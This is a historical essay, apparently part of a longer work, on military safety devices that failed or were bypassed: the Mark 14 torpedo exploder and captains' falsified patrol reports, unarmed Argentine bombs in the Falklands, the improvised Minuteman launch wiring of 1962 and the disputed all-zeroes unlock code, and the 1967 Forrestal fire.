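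Cost was one reason, at about $10,000 per torpedo, and secrecy was another. The Bureau issued the fleet a dummy exploder and did not reveal the real one to selected officers until the summer of 1941. Most of its tests also took place at the same magnetic latitude, although a hull's effect on the magnetic field varies with latitude. In 1939 engineers at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, reported premature explosions that they could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport was not testing the device properly. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate.

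A separate fault made the torpedo run about 10 feet deeper than its crew had set it. In peacetime exercises, crews aimed the torpedo to pass beneath the target ship so that neither would be damaged. In *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, Cox (2017), the director of the Navy's history command, notes that the practice torpedoes carried an upward-looking camera instead of the magnetic sensor. A torpedo that ran too deep therefore still counted as a success.

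Newport had an instrument to record depth, but the water pressure where it was mounted caused the same error in it as in the torpedo's depth control, so the two readings agreed. Two locks on a fuze can fail together in a similar way. In 1938 a destroyer command off California saw torpedoes come up with mud on their noses after running in 90 feet of water, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

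### How one fault hid the next

In early 1942 the Bureau advised captains to set torpedoes with magnetic exploders to pass 10 feet below the enemy's keel. Because of the depth error, they passed about 20 feet below it, often too far for the trigger to respond. Both the magnetic trigger and the depth mechanism were untested, but according to HistoryNet, the Bureau dismissed complaints about depth by arguing that the trigger would still set off any torpedo that passed under a shallow-draft ship.

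Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who then commanded the submarines based in western Australia, used a fishing net to measure how deep the torpedoes ran. In June 1942 the submarine Skipjack fired two torpedoes set for 10 feet, and they tore through the net at 25 and 18 feet. The Bureau disputed his method, so he repeated the test. On 1 August the Bureau accepted that the torpedo ran 10 feet too deep. According to Cox, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, by the time of the first tests.

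After captains corrected their depth settings, more torpedoes exploded early. A torpedo running at the right depth entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and a badly adjusted exploder could go off 50 feet short of the hull. A third fault, in the firing pin, went undiscovered for another year.

Premature explosions were hard to tell from hits. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at Japanese aircraft carriers from 880 and 650 yards. The crew heard seven explosions and had good reason to think they were hits. But all seven torpedoes had exploded before reaching their targets and caused only minor damage.

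### Refusal, concealment and the order

Nearly all captains asked permission to deactivate the exploder as they came to suspect it, according to Cox, but their superiors refused. Some deactivated it anyway, then exaggerated the tonnage of their targets in their patrol reports to justify using more torpedoes on each.

The shortage of torpedoes helps explain why captains lied about the size of their targets. Submarines fired an average of 160 torpedoes a month in 1942, while factories made about 60 of the newest type a month at the start of the war, and the Navy encouraged captains to fire only one or two at each target. A torpedo that exploded against a ship's side was less likely to sink it than one that exploded under the keel, so a captain who had disabled the trigger might want to fire more. He could justify the extra torpedoes by reporting a bigger target.

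Cox does not say how many captains did this, but according to the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their supporters, crews were often disconnecting the magnetic trigger by early 1943. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* says that many of Lockwood's commanders had already disconnected it when he finally ordered them to. By then, the practice may have been fairly widely known, even though some captains hid it from their superiors.

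Lockwood had by this time taken command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines at Pearl Harbor. He collected his captains' reports and also had access to intercepted Japanese radio messages that described torpedoes exploding early. The messages were especially valuable because the Japanese had no reason to excuse an American captain's miss. In Washington he told a conference of submarine officers that if the Bureau could not supply torpedoes that worked, someone should design a boat hook for ripping the plates off enemy ships. Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief and an old friend of Lockwood's, accused him of trying to discredit the Bureau.

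The Bureau had already conceded part of the case, as correspondence traced in a second Naval Submarine League article shows. On 27 April 1943 it stated that the exploder was prone to go off early at depth settings of 12 feet or less, and recommended disconnecting the magnetic feature and relying on contact. In early May, however, it proposed keeping the magnetic feature with a longer arming run, 700 yards instead of 450, and other restrictions. It expected this to improve effectiveness by 10 to 30 per cent. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, rejected the longer run. Tunny's attack suggests a reason, because at 650 yards a torpedo that needed 700 to arm would have reached the carrier unable to explode.

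On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to deactivate the magnetic exploders. (The Bureau's history gives 24 July, but most other accounts give June.) The Bureau asked for his reasons the next day. Nimitz replied that the device was ineffective and that it was impractical for captains to fire it only under the conditions the Bureau wanted.

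His order did not cover the submarines in Australia, now under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the team that designed the exploder two decades earlier. Christie told his captains to keep using it. According to Invention & Technology, he trusted the exploder and wanted the greater damage it could do. The Bureau's history on ibiblio says he was not satisfied with it but feared that if his command also gave it up, nobody would develop it further during the war.

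In July a torpedo fired by Christie's submarine Grouper exploded early and showered the submarine with fragments. In August two torpedoes from Silversides exploded early and warned the target, which escaped. Grouper's captain, Commander H. P. Hottle, wrote in his patrol report that it would be better to sink ships than to waste chances proving the worth of "a really useless mechanism". Christie's submarines kept the magnetic trigger until March 1944, when a new naval commander overruled him.

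### What concealment did to the evidence

Hottle's complaint gave his superiors something they could use. A falsified report took information away, because engineers can work out how often a device fails only if they know which weapons had it switched on. If a share p of working exploders go off early, and captains have secretly disabled a share d of them, an engineer who counts every torpedo fired will find a rate of

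p(1 − d).

If the true rate of early explosions was 10 per cent and captains had disabled half the exploders, the reports would show 5 per cent. Submariners believed that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau concluded from combat reports that the rate was no more than 2 per cent. Secret disabling alone could explain that gap only if captains had switched off four exploders in five, which seems too many. Much of the rest of the gap probably came from mistaking early explosions for hits, which look much the same through a periscope.

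Exaggerated tonnage spoiled the data in another way. How much a ship disturbs the magnetic field depends partly on its size, and the Bureau later gave captains a formula for using the exploder that accounted for the target's beam and draught. Anyone checking such a formula against patrol reports would have needed to know the targets' true size.

Concealment also discouraged captains from reporting duds, because they could not fully describe a torpedo's failure to explode on impact without admitting that the magnetic trigger was off. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. The Bureau's history acknowledges that this was untrue but points out, with some justice, that the figure came from the fleet.

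Even careful captains misjudged their results. In American Heritage, a submariner recalls sincerely believing that his crew had sunk a tanker, but the violent explosion they felt was probably their own torpedo circling back. According to Defense Media Network, US submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships sunk, but Japanese records later showed 109. The Navy thought it was using about seven torpedoes for each ship sunk, when it was using about thirteen.

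The captains who falsified reports therefore made an already poor record worse and helped keep the evidence against the exploder weak. Their superiors had refused permission partly because that evidence looked weak.

### How far the captains were right

Nimitz's order stopped the premature explosions in his command and exposed the fault in the firing pin. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa crippled a large Japanese tanker and then fired at it from about 850 yards, at a right angle to its side. Between eight and eleven torpedoes, depending on the account, failed to explode. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff and dropped dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven out of ten failed when they hit the plate squarely, because the impact caused so much friction on the pin's guides that the pin could not strike hard enough. When the plate was at an angle, the pin worked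 every time. Workshops made a lighter pin, and Barb sailed with the first modified torpedoes on 30 September.

So the captains were right about the magnetic trigger but wrong to expect that the contact mechanism would work without it. This weakens the case for disabling the trigger on their own authority, because it released the firing pin without impact and could have set off some torpedoes that would otherwise have been duds. Until October 1943, a captain who switched it off gave up those explosions in exchange for fewer premature ones, and the disputed failure rates make it impossible to say whether this was a net gain.

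The open order to deactivate the magnetic trigger helped expose the firing-pin fault, which had stayed hidden during the months when captains disabled the trigger secretly. Once the whole fleet relied on contact detonation and captains could say so, Lockwood's staff found the fault and corrected it within about three months. By January 1944 the torpedoes were performing well almost everywhere, and most of the fleet was not using the magnetic trigger. This is the best evidence that deactivating it was the right decision.

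The Bureau had some reason to doubt the crews. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same waters. Crews made two-fifths of their attacks from periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's speed or the result of a shot. *Damn the torpedoes (2017)*, a Montana State University study based on patrol reports and official letters, goes further and argues that the naval command's denial was inevitable.

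That is hard to accept when a net and a few torpedoes were enough to show how deep they ran. Blandy himself wrote to Newport, after more than a year and a half of war, that much of the current work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He ordered that the Navy test any future torpedo device in conditions as close as possible to battle before adopting it.

### Bombs that struck too soon

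In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet to recapture them. Argentine pilots attacked at very low level, below the ships' radar horizon, so the British could not detect or engage them until they were close. *Lessons of the Falklands* (1983), a US Department of the Navy study, counts nine ships that survived hits from bombs that could have destroyed them but did not explode. Including the frigate Antelope, at least ten ships were hit by bombs that failed to explode on impact. Two lodged in Antelope on 23 May, and she sank after one exploded while a disposal team was trying to disarm it. The study praises the pilots' courage and blames "inattention to ordnance fuzing" for wasting it.

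An arming delay protects the aircraft that drops the bomb. A bomb without a parachute or other brake keeps most of the aircraft's forward speed, so the aircraft is almost directly above it when it lands. If air resistance is ignored, a bomb released in level flight from height h reaches the sea in

t = √(2h/g)

seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. From 100 metres it falls for about 4.5 seconds, and from 30 metres for about 2.5. A fuze that needed three seconds to arm, a figure chosen only for illustration, would work in the first case and leave an inert bomb in the second. Flying lower protected the pilot from missiles but made the bomb less likely to explode.

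Some of the failures may have had other causes. On 12 May a bomb passed through the destroyer Glasgow without exploding. Even an armed bomb might do this if its fuze had a short delay to let it penetrate, because it could pass through a thin-hulled ship before the delay ended. The bombs also differed. According to Gerding's *Skyhawk A4*, Argentine Skyhawks carried either British-made 1,000-pound bombs or smaller Spanish or American bombs with brakes, which let the aircraft get ahead of the bomb before it landed.

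Argentine pilots leaving at high speed could not easily tell whether a bomb that hit had exploded inside the ship. The British could tell, and had good reason to keep the failures secret. The RAF Bomb Disposal Association's *RAF Bomb Disposal Unit Deployment to the Falkland Islands* describes unexploded bombs aboard the landing ships Sir Galahad and Sir Lancelot and another in the frigate Argonaut's magazine. According to Naval Gazing's *Falklands Part 16*, the BBC reported on 23 May that ships at the landing area had unexploded bombs aboard, and the report infuriated the British commander, Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward. The Argentines could now learn about their bombs from British broadcasts, much as the Americans had learned about their torpedoes from Japanese radio in 1943.

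According to a familiar account of the war, Argentine armourers then altered the bombs to explode after a shorter fall. This is plausible, but the sequence of attacks neither confirms it nor shows when it happened. Bombs destroyed the frigate Ardent on 21 May, the same day that others failed to explode in Argonaut and the destroyer Antrim. Bombs also failed in the landing ships on 24 May, but on 25 May several hit the destroyer Coventry, which capsized. Fuzes altered overnight could explain the different result, but so could a slightly higher release, a different type of bomb or chance. The sequence also doesn't show whether anyone who altered the bombs had orders to do so.

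The case therefore shows that a safety feature could stop a weapon from working in conditions its designers had not allowed for, but it is weak evidence that crews bypassed the feature, or that doing so worked. Shortening a bomb's arming delay would also have reduced the aircraft's protection, whereas disabling a torpedo's magnetic trigger left in place the 450-yard arming run that protected the submarine. A pilot 30 metres above an exploding 1,000-pound bomb could be hit by its fragments. If several aircraft attacked in line, the first one's bomb could also endanger those behind it.

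## Minuteman missiles in 1962 and the dispute over their unlock codes

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force bypassed a safeguard on the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that could carry a nuclear warhead from an underground silo in Montana to the Soviet Union. The safeguard protected command authority, unlike the arming delays on torpedoes and bombs, which protected the crews that fired them.

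### Why a launch needed two control centres

Hallsell (2021), the official historian of Malmstrom Air Force Base, writes in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* that the first Minuteman wing, at Malmstrom, was to have 150 missiles in flights of ten. Each flight had one underground launch control centre, where a crew of two watched the silos, which were several miles apart. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, a Minuteman crew that received a coded order would check that it was genuine and then open a small red safe that held two launch keys.

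Engineers had designed the system to require launch commands from two different centres, so that no single crew could turn those two keys and fire, by mistake or on purpose.

Two crews, like the two locks on a fuze, give the most protection if they fail independently. The crews are miles apart, which protects against problems confined to one room, such as a faulty panel, an intruder or a domineering officer. A badly worded message could still mislead both crews.

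Another centre can also stop a launch. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), at least two centres in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each missile and cancel a launch command. If only one centre sends the command, a timer delays the launch so that the others can cancel it, by at least 30 minutes on some versions of the system and six hours on another. The equipment of 1962 may have worked differently.

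### Andrus's improvisation

President John F. Kennedy announced on 22 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. General Thomas Power headed Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. After the speech, Power told Colonel Burton Andrus, the commander at Malmstrom, to find out whether the wing could ready its first ten missiles and to find a way to launch them.

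The ten silos of this group, Alpha flight, were complete, but the wing had only one control centre. Andrus said he had to "kluge the system", engineers' slang for improvising a clumsy fix. His airmen added the critical part of a second launch control unit to the circuits in Alpha's centre. Two crews could then sit in the same room and turn four keys at once.

The first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October. It was in a silo near the town of Neihart, according to *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022). The whole flight was on alert five days later, after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba. A second flight followed on 11 December.

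The improvised system still required four people and four keys, but they could now all be in one room. Whoever controlled that room had everything needed to send a valid launch command without the cooperation of a crew elsewhere. Andrus seems to have been proud of the work. He wrote that he had served in Strategic Air Command long enough to believe "the weapon system had not yet been invented that professional airmen could not outsmart".

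### What took the place of the second centre

The wing had accepted the missiles before the contractors finished testing them, and its maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. Strategic Air Command therefore asked the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division to review immediately whether the flight could launch by accident, and the system passed the review.

The Air Force added a physical safeguard anyway. Airmen closed the heavy steel lids over the silos, disconnected the explosive charges that would blow them open, and locked each missile's safety control switch in the safe position. A missile launched by accident would have exploded inside its silo. The explosion could have killed people nearby and scattered nuclear material, but the missile would not have reached the Soviet Union.

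These compensating controls also restored part of what the wing had lost. To launch, the crews in the control centre now needed people at the silos to reconnect the charges. The historian Michael Dobbs, whom Hallsell quotes, says the maintenance men would then have had to jump into a pickup truck and "run like hell". Hallsell calls them a suicide squad, because a man who escaped the outgoing missile might well have died when a Soviet one arrived.

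Andrus did not think the risk had gone. He recalled that his men were nervous because being "99% sure that you can't have an inadvertent launch is not good enough" when a mistake could start a world war. He was surely speaking loosely. Taken literally for each missile, 99 per cent would leave a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or nearly one in ten, that at least one missile in the flight would launch by accident.

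Some evidence suggests that the worry was reasonable. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of nuclear safety, quotes a 1962 crew checklist for an alarm that sounded when about half of the conditions for a launch had occurred and one more error or malfunction could start the countdown. Crews had a procedure that would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, according to Blair, they could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile. He says that security teams parked trucks on lids several times during the Cold War, but he gives no dates or source.

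Strategic Air Command gained very little firepower in return for these risks. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that it already had about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike Soviet targets by 24 October. Ten more warheads added about a third of one per cent, and contractors had to stay at the Minuteman sites to keep the missiles on alert. Power may have valued the missiles more than their small number implies, because he could not know how long the crisis would last or how many of his other weapons would survive a Soviet attack. The Air Force also gained a successful first trial of its new missile, which Hallsell lists among the reasons Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, authorised 1,000 Minutemen.

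### Sagan's darker reading

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, studied the same events for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He described his findings at a conference shortly before the book was published, and Connor reported them in *The Independent* under the title *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. Sagan said that officers at Malmstrom had rigged their missiles to give themselves an "independent ability to launch missiles immediately". He also said that someone altered the evidence in an investigation after the crisis to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done.

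Sagan and the Air Force's historian agree that airmen bypassed the safety system but differ over who wanted this. In Hallsell's account, Andrus was carrying out an order from the head of Strategic Air Command, whereas Sagan describes officers who had given themselves the ability to launch and concealed it.

Both accounts could be partly right. Power ordered a result, but Hallsell's account does not show that Power approved the wiring or that Kennedy and McNamara knew of it. Officers could have obeyed Power and still hidden the details from investigators. Hallsell does not mention an investigation, so he neither supports nor contradicts the charge of altered evidence. His description of the wiring comes from Andrus's undated recollections, and Andrus had an obvious interest in presenting it as authorised. Connor does not say what evidence Sagan had found.

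Sagan's word "immediately" is harder to accept, because crews could not have launched at once while the lids were locked and their explosive charges disconnected. Hallsell does not say how long those restrictions lasted. But Sagan's larger point does not depend on speed. Four officers in one room could send a launch command without another centre's agreement, and the secret code that might have stopped them may not have existed in any useful form.

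### Eight zeroes

A Minuteman crew launches a missile in two steps. The crew first enables, or unlocks, the missile, a step that an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. The crew then sends the launch command. The later dispute is about the code for the unlocking step.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounted a conversation in which McNamara, the former defence secretary, said he had personally made sure the Minuteman force had special locks against unauthorised launch. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set their combinations to all zeroes, so everyone knew them. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorised it. According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order.

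Blair had first-hand knowledge of part of the period because he was a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson's *Q&A* (2018). He recalled a checklist instruction for crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero.

The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the denial: "A code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman. According to *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), on the popular history site Commonplace Facts, the military also said that a launch involves two separate processes and uses codes that are not stored in the control centres.

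Blair responded with documents in 2015. A technical manual that took effect in June 1973 gave 00000000 as the normal setting for the eight code wheels on the unlocking panel. The launch checklist had a step for turning the panel's switch but none for entering a code. By March 1978 the manual gave a different normal setting and had added a step for the crew to enter an unlock code. Blair said the crew received the new code only as part of a launch order.

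Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which was written decades before the dispute. The history describes a plan to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the unlocking code from it. With new panels, crews could unlock a missile only after receiving a code from outside. Before the change, the centres must therefore have held everything their crews needed to unlock the missiles. Blair complained that the Air Force had shown Congress the new panel and implied that crews had followed its procedure throughout the 1970s.

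The Air Force's sentence could still be literally true. Once a crew member turned the switch, the old panel sent a stored code to the rest of the launch equipment. If "code" means that stored code, it might not have been eight zeroes, even if the wheels had to show eight zeroes before the panel would send it. In that case the two sides were using "code" to mean different things, and Blair was right about what mattered for safety.

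Some of Blair's claims remain unproven. The manual gives zeroes as the setting "under normal conditions", so the evidence that crews would have left the wheels at zero in a war comes from the checklist and Blair's memory. Both date from the early 1970s. For the 1960s he relies mainly on the absence of unlock codes from earlier checklists. He also cites no order or letter showing that Strategic Air Command chose zeroes to defeat the lock, although he plainly believes it did.

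The motive is at least plausible. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, as saying that planners "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist quoted by Commonplace Facts, agrees that the command generally resisted technical safeguards that might make the weapons harder to use. However, this resistance does not show who set the wheels or why.

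### The locks Kennedy ordered

Blair called the Minuteman locks permissive action links, devices that keep a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who had studied these devices, objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that a permissive action link is part of the weapon itself, while the Minuteman panel controlled the missile that carried it. The panel would not have protected a warhead that a thief had removed from the missile.

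The distinction also weakens the claim that Strategic Air Command evaded a presidential order. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for US nuclear weapons in Europe, so his order did not cover missiles in Montana. Bellovin says the links were meant to keep American control over weapons in allied hands and to stop an invading army from using any it captured. They were not primarily a defence against American launch officers. The case that the command deceived its civilian superiors rests largely on what McNamara told Blair more than 35 years after leaving office.

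Bellovin, however, accepted the story of the zeroes and was not particularly surprised by it. The Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure might prevent it from using its weapons in a war. He also thought Blair was right about the danger of intruders seizing a silo.

### How a lock can restrain nobody

A code lock restrains only people who do not know the code. Eight decimal digits allow

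10⁸ = 100,000,000

combinations. At ten seconds a try, an intruder would need about 16 years on average to find a secret one. An intruder who has heard that the answer is all zeroes needs one try, and a crew that works beside the panel every day needs none. The hardware is identical in all three cases, so an inspector who confirms that the lock is installed and working has learned nothing about whether it restrains anyone.

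The checklist Blair describes made the problem worse because it ensured that the lock stayed open, whereas checklists usually help crews keep a safeguard in force. Crews could maintain the bypass simply by following the rules, and the most conscientious would have done so most reliably. If McNamara's account is accurate, Strategic Air Command had ordered the bypass while he, the Pentagon's civilian head, believed that the lock worked.

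The code became a real restraint in 1977, when higher command began to hold it instead of the control centre. Blair and Garry Brewer had argued in an article that year that terrorists might seize the missiles' controls, and Bellovin thought that officials had responded to it. Strategic Air Command's history attributes the change to cost-cutting. The command wanted fewer crews, who would have to work more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty.

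The programme cut crew numbers by a third, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* dates the change to a single 24-hour shift to July 1977, which fits Blair's account. Blair says that crews had long slept on duty, in breach of the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear controls, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. Strategic Air Command thus made the violation official practice and added a working lock to compensate for the lack of a second person watching.

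Under the 1996 rules, both officers must be awake if the centre's heavy blast door is open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in 2013 crews at two bases deliberately left the door open while one officer slept. The Air Force punished the officers involved. By then, though, an intruder who came through the door would have lacked the unlock code.

### Rules for an emergency

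The 1996 rules state that "Safety rules always apply, even during war". They also allow a commander to deviate from a specific rule in an emergency, which the Pentagon defined as an unexpected situation in which accident, natural events or combat have made people or equipment unavailable. However, no commander may fire a nuclear weapon until a launch order has arrived and the crew has confirmed it is genuine.

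These rules date from 34 years after Power's order and would have fitted Malmstrom poorly, because its second centre was unfinished and no fighting had begun. However, the 1996 edition also allows something close to Andrus's arrangement, which it calls "emergency combat capability". The Air Force already used that term in 1962 for unfinished missile sites that Strategic Air Command could take over. Under the 1996 rules, one centre may operate with two full crews. At least two of the four officers must stay awake, and both crews must confirm the order before unlocking or launching a missile.

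Outside such periods of raised readiness, the rules require airmen to give up the ability to fire a missile if only one centre can control it. They must either lock the missile's safety switch, as they did in 1962, or remove the launch codes from the centre's equipment. The emergency clause lets a commander change how airmen guard and handle a weapon, but leaves the decision to use it with higher authority. If Blair is right about the zeroes, such a limit would have depended before 1977 on the people holding the keys to obey it.

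## The fire on USS Forrestal, 1967

On 29 July 1967, off the coast of North Vietnam, a rocket accidentally fired from a fighter parked on the deck of the American aircraft carrier Forrestal. The fire that followed killed 134 men. Two safeguards should have kept the rocket from firing until the fighter reached the catapult. The crew had given up one of them, and perhaps both, to launch aircraft faster.

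The Minuteman's designers had kept two launch crews miles apart so that one failure would not defeat both, but the rocket's two safeguards were on the same launcher, and the same sailors handled them.

### The pin and the plug

The Zuni was an unguided five-inch rocket that aircraft carried in pods of four. *Was it the Radar?*, a two-part *In Compliance Magazine* article for electrical engineers, counts six interlocks that had to be released before the rocket could fire. The pilot had to select the weapon, turn on a master arming switch and press the trigger. A switch on the landing gear doors should have blocked firing while the wheels were down. The deck crew controlled the last two, which were on the launcher.

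One safeguard was a safety pin with a red streamer. While in place, it held a switch in a position that interrupted the firing circuit. The other was a plug on a short cable, called a pigtail, which carried power and the firing signal from the aircraft to the launcher. Until a sailor plugged it in, no current from the aircraft could reach the rocket. Both were physical barriers, but only a procedure required sailors to wait until the aircraft was at the catapult before removing the pin or connecting the plug.

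Crews had good reasons to wait until the aircraft was on the catapult before connecting the plug. Pilots started their engines on power from a cart and then switched to the aircraft's own generators. Ordnance crews had regularly measured voltage surges in F-4 Phantom fighters during that switch, and connecting the plug at the catapult avoided them. An aircraft on the catapult also pointed out to sea, where a stray rocket would do little harm. But The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* describes the official instruction as vague. It told crews to connect the plug "just before takeoff", which most took to mean on the catapult.

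### Who agreed to the change

Connecting the plugs at the catapult could add minutes to each launch, and pilots and squadron commanders complained. Sailors in a hurry also bent the connectors' contacts, which could cause short circuits later. So there was a modest safety argument for connecting the plugs earlier and more slowly.

The Navy's investigators traced the change to a meeting of the ship's Weapons Coordination Board. A memorandum dated 8 July, three weeks before the fire, allowed crews to connect the plugs while aircraft were still parked, "leaving only safety pin removal at the cat [catapult]". The memorandum went to the ship's operations officer but never reached Captain John Beling, who had to approve any such change.

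In Compliance Magazine gives a different origin for the shortcut. On the voyage from Norfolk, Virginia, weapons handlers from carriers that had already served in the Pacific told Forrestal's deck crews about it. Forrestal's crews and their supervisors said that earlier captains had approved it "by waiver". Both accounts may be true, if the board adopted a practice that the crews had learned from other ships. Beling did not sign a waiver in either account. He testified that nobody had told him about the practice and that he would never have approved it.

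Sailors who connected the plugs early therefore had reason to think that they were following an approved procedure and that a commander had ordered the bypass. The captain did not know about it, although nobody seems to have tried to hide it from him.

The memorandum relied on the pin staying in until the aircraft reached the catapult, and there is no sign that anyone approved removing it sooner. But during large strikes, crews often pulled the pins early to save more time. The pins also fitted loosely. Witnesses said the wind over the deck, typically 33 to 39 miles an hour during a launch, had blown some of them out, and crews clearing debris from the deck found several in the days before the fire.

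Accounts differ on what happened to the pin on 29 July. According to In Compliance Magazine, a weapons loader, Petty Officer James Wilson, connected the plug and pulled the pin on the same Phantom at 10:45 a.m. Navy investigators thought the wind had probably blown the pin free, but they could not examine the aircraft because the crew had pushed it overboard during the fire. The two safeguards failed for separate reasons if the pin blew free, but if Wilson pulled it, one man in a hurry defeated both, much as crews at Jutland had opened both the cordite cases and the magazine doors to load faster. Either way, the officers who had agreed to the early connection were relying on a pin that was no longer in place.

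The Phantom's pilot, Lieutenant Commander James Bangert, was his squadron's armament safety officer. He disliked the early connection, but his crew assured him it was approved. He got into the cockpit believing the pin was still in.

### The surge and the fire

At 10:51 Bangert switched to his aircraft's generators. A surge ran through the plug, jumped from the power line to the firing line and ignited a rocket. He testified that his master arming switch was off and his hands were on other controls. The four interlocks in the aircraft could not stop the surge because it bypassed the firing circuit they controlled. Only the pin and the plug could have stopped it. Navy engineers had called an accidental firing on deck impossible with all six safeguards in place.

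The rocket flew about 100 feet across the deck, severed a crewman's arm and tore open the fuel tank of an A-4 Skyhawk, a light attack aircraft. The board of investigation thought it hit Lieutenant Commander Fred White's aircraft, but some witnesses thought it hit the one beside it, flown by the future senator John McCain. Stewart (2004), in *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy*, writes that the rocket passed through the Skyhawk without exploding and fell into the sea. The warhead's own safety mechanism had worked, but particles of burning propellant ignited the spilled fuel.

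At least one 1,000-pound bomb fell from White's aircraft into the flames. Chief Gerald Farrier, who led the deck's firefighting team, tried to cool the bomb with a hand-held extinguisher. It exploded about 94 seconds after the fire began, killing Farrier and almost all of his team. A second bomb exploded nine seconds later.

The explosions blew holes in the armoured deck, and burning fuel poured into the crew's sleeping quarters. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)* reports that 50 men died where they slept. Cox (2017), in *H-008-6*, describes how untrained sailors took over the hoses and some sprayed water on the burning fuel, washing away foam that others had laid. The last fire below decks burned until 4 a.m. the next day. In all, 134 men died and 161 were injured. The fire destroyed 21 aircraft and damaged 40 others. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA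 59) Fire* puts the losses at more than $130 million.

Rear Admiral Forsyth Massey, who led the investigation, had to find the source of the rocket without being able to examine the aircraft. A forward-facing deck camera had recorded an odd flash, and Massey suspected that the curved window in front of the camera had reflected something behind it. He sent men to set off a strobe light at various places on the after deck. When they set it off where Bangert's Phantom had stood, the same flash appeared on the screen. Tests on other Phantoms reproduced the voltage surge.

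A 1995 NASA publication nevertheless blamed the ship's radar for setting off weapons on a landing aircraft. In Compliance Magazine objects that no aircraft could have landed on a deck packed for a launch, and that neither radar's main beam was pointing at Bangert's aircraft. Engineers who know only the radar version would conclude that the ship needed better electrical shielding and miss the decision to connect the plugs early.

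### A pin that may not have worked

Admiral Thomas Moorer, the head of the Navy, asked retired Admiral James Russell to review the findings. According to In Compliance Magazine, Russell reported that the switch under the pin was badly designed. It regularly shorted in bench tests, often regardless of whether the pin was fully in place. Pins also corroded in the salt air and did not seat properly.

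If Russell was right, the early connection was the more serious of the two changes. A disconnected plug would have kept the surge from reaching the rocket, but once the plug was connected, the rocket might have fired even with the pin in place. The board had given up an effective safeguard and relied on a pin that often failed. Its members had little reason to suspect this, since the Navy's engineers had vouched for the system. The pins that crews found on the deck in the days before the fire were a reason to reconsider the early connection, but crews were still connecting the plugs early on 29 July.

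### The bombs that Beling accepted

Beling did know about the other great danger on his deck, a supply of old bombs. The Navy was dropping 1,000-pound bombs on North Vietnam faster than factories could make them, and the ammunition ship Diamond Head had supplied Forrestal with an old type, the AN-M65. The National Interest's *USS Forrestal* quotes the journalist J. M. Caiella as saying that these bombs were at least 14 years old and had been stored in the open in a hot, humid climate. The ship's ordnance officer called them an imminent danger and wanted them thrown overboard. Cox writes that this would have meant cancelling the day's mission, so Beling reluctantly accepted the risk.

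The captain accepted the old bombs after learning that USS Diamond Head had no others. As compensating controls, he had them kept on the flight deck, because an explosion in the magazine could have destroyed the ship, and ordered crews to use them up as quickly as possible. Ten of the bombs left safely with the first strike that morning, and ten more were on aircraft waiting to launch when the rocket fired.

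None of this gave the firefighters more time. Farrier's team had trained with the newer Mark 83 bomb and expected to have about ten minutes before a bomb in a fire became dangerous. Even that estimate may have had little basis, since *The USS FORRESTAL (CVA-59) fire and munition explosions* states that the Navy had no data on how long munitions could endure a fuel fire or how violently they would react. The newer bombs did much better in the fire, however. Cox reports that at least nine bombs exploded on the flight deck, eight of them AN-M65s.

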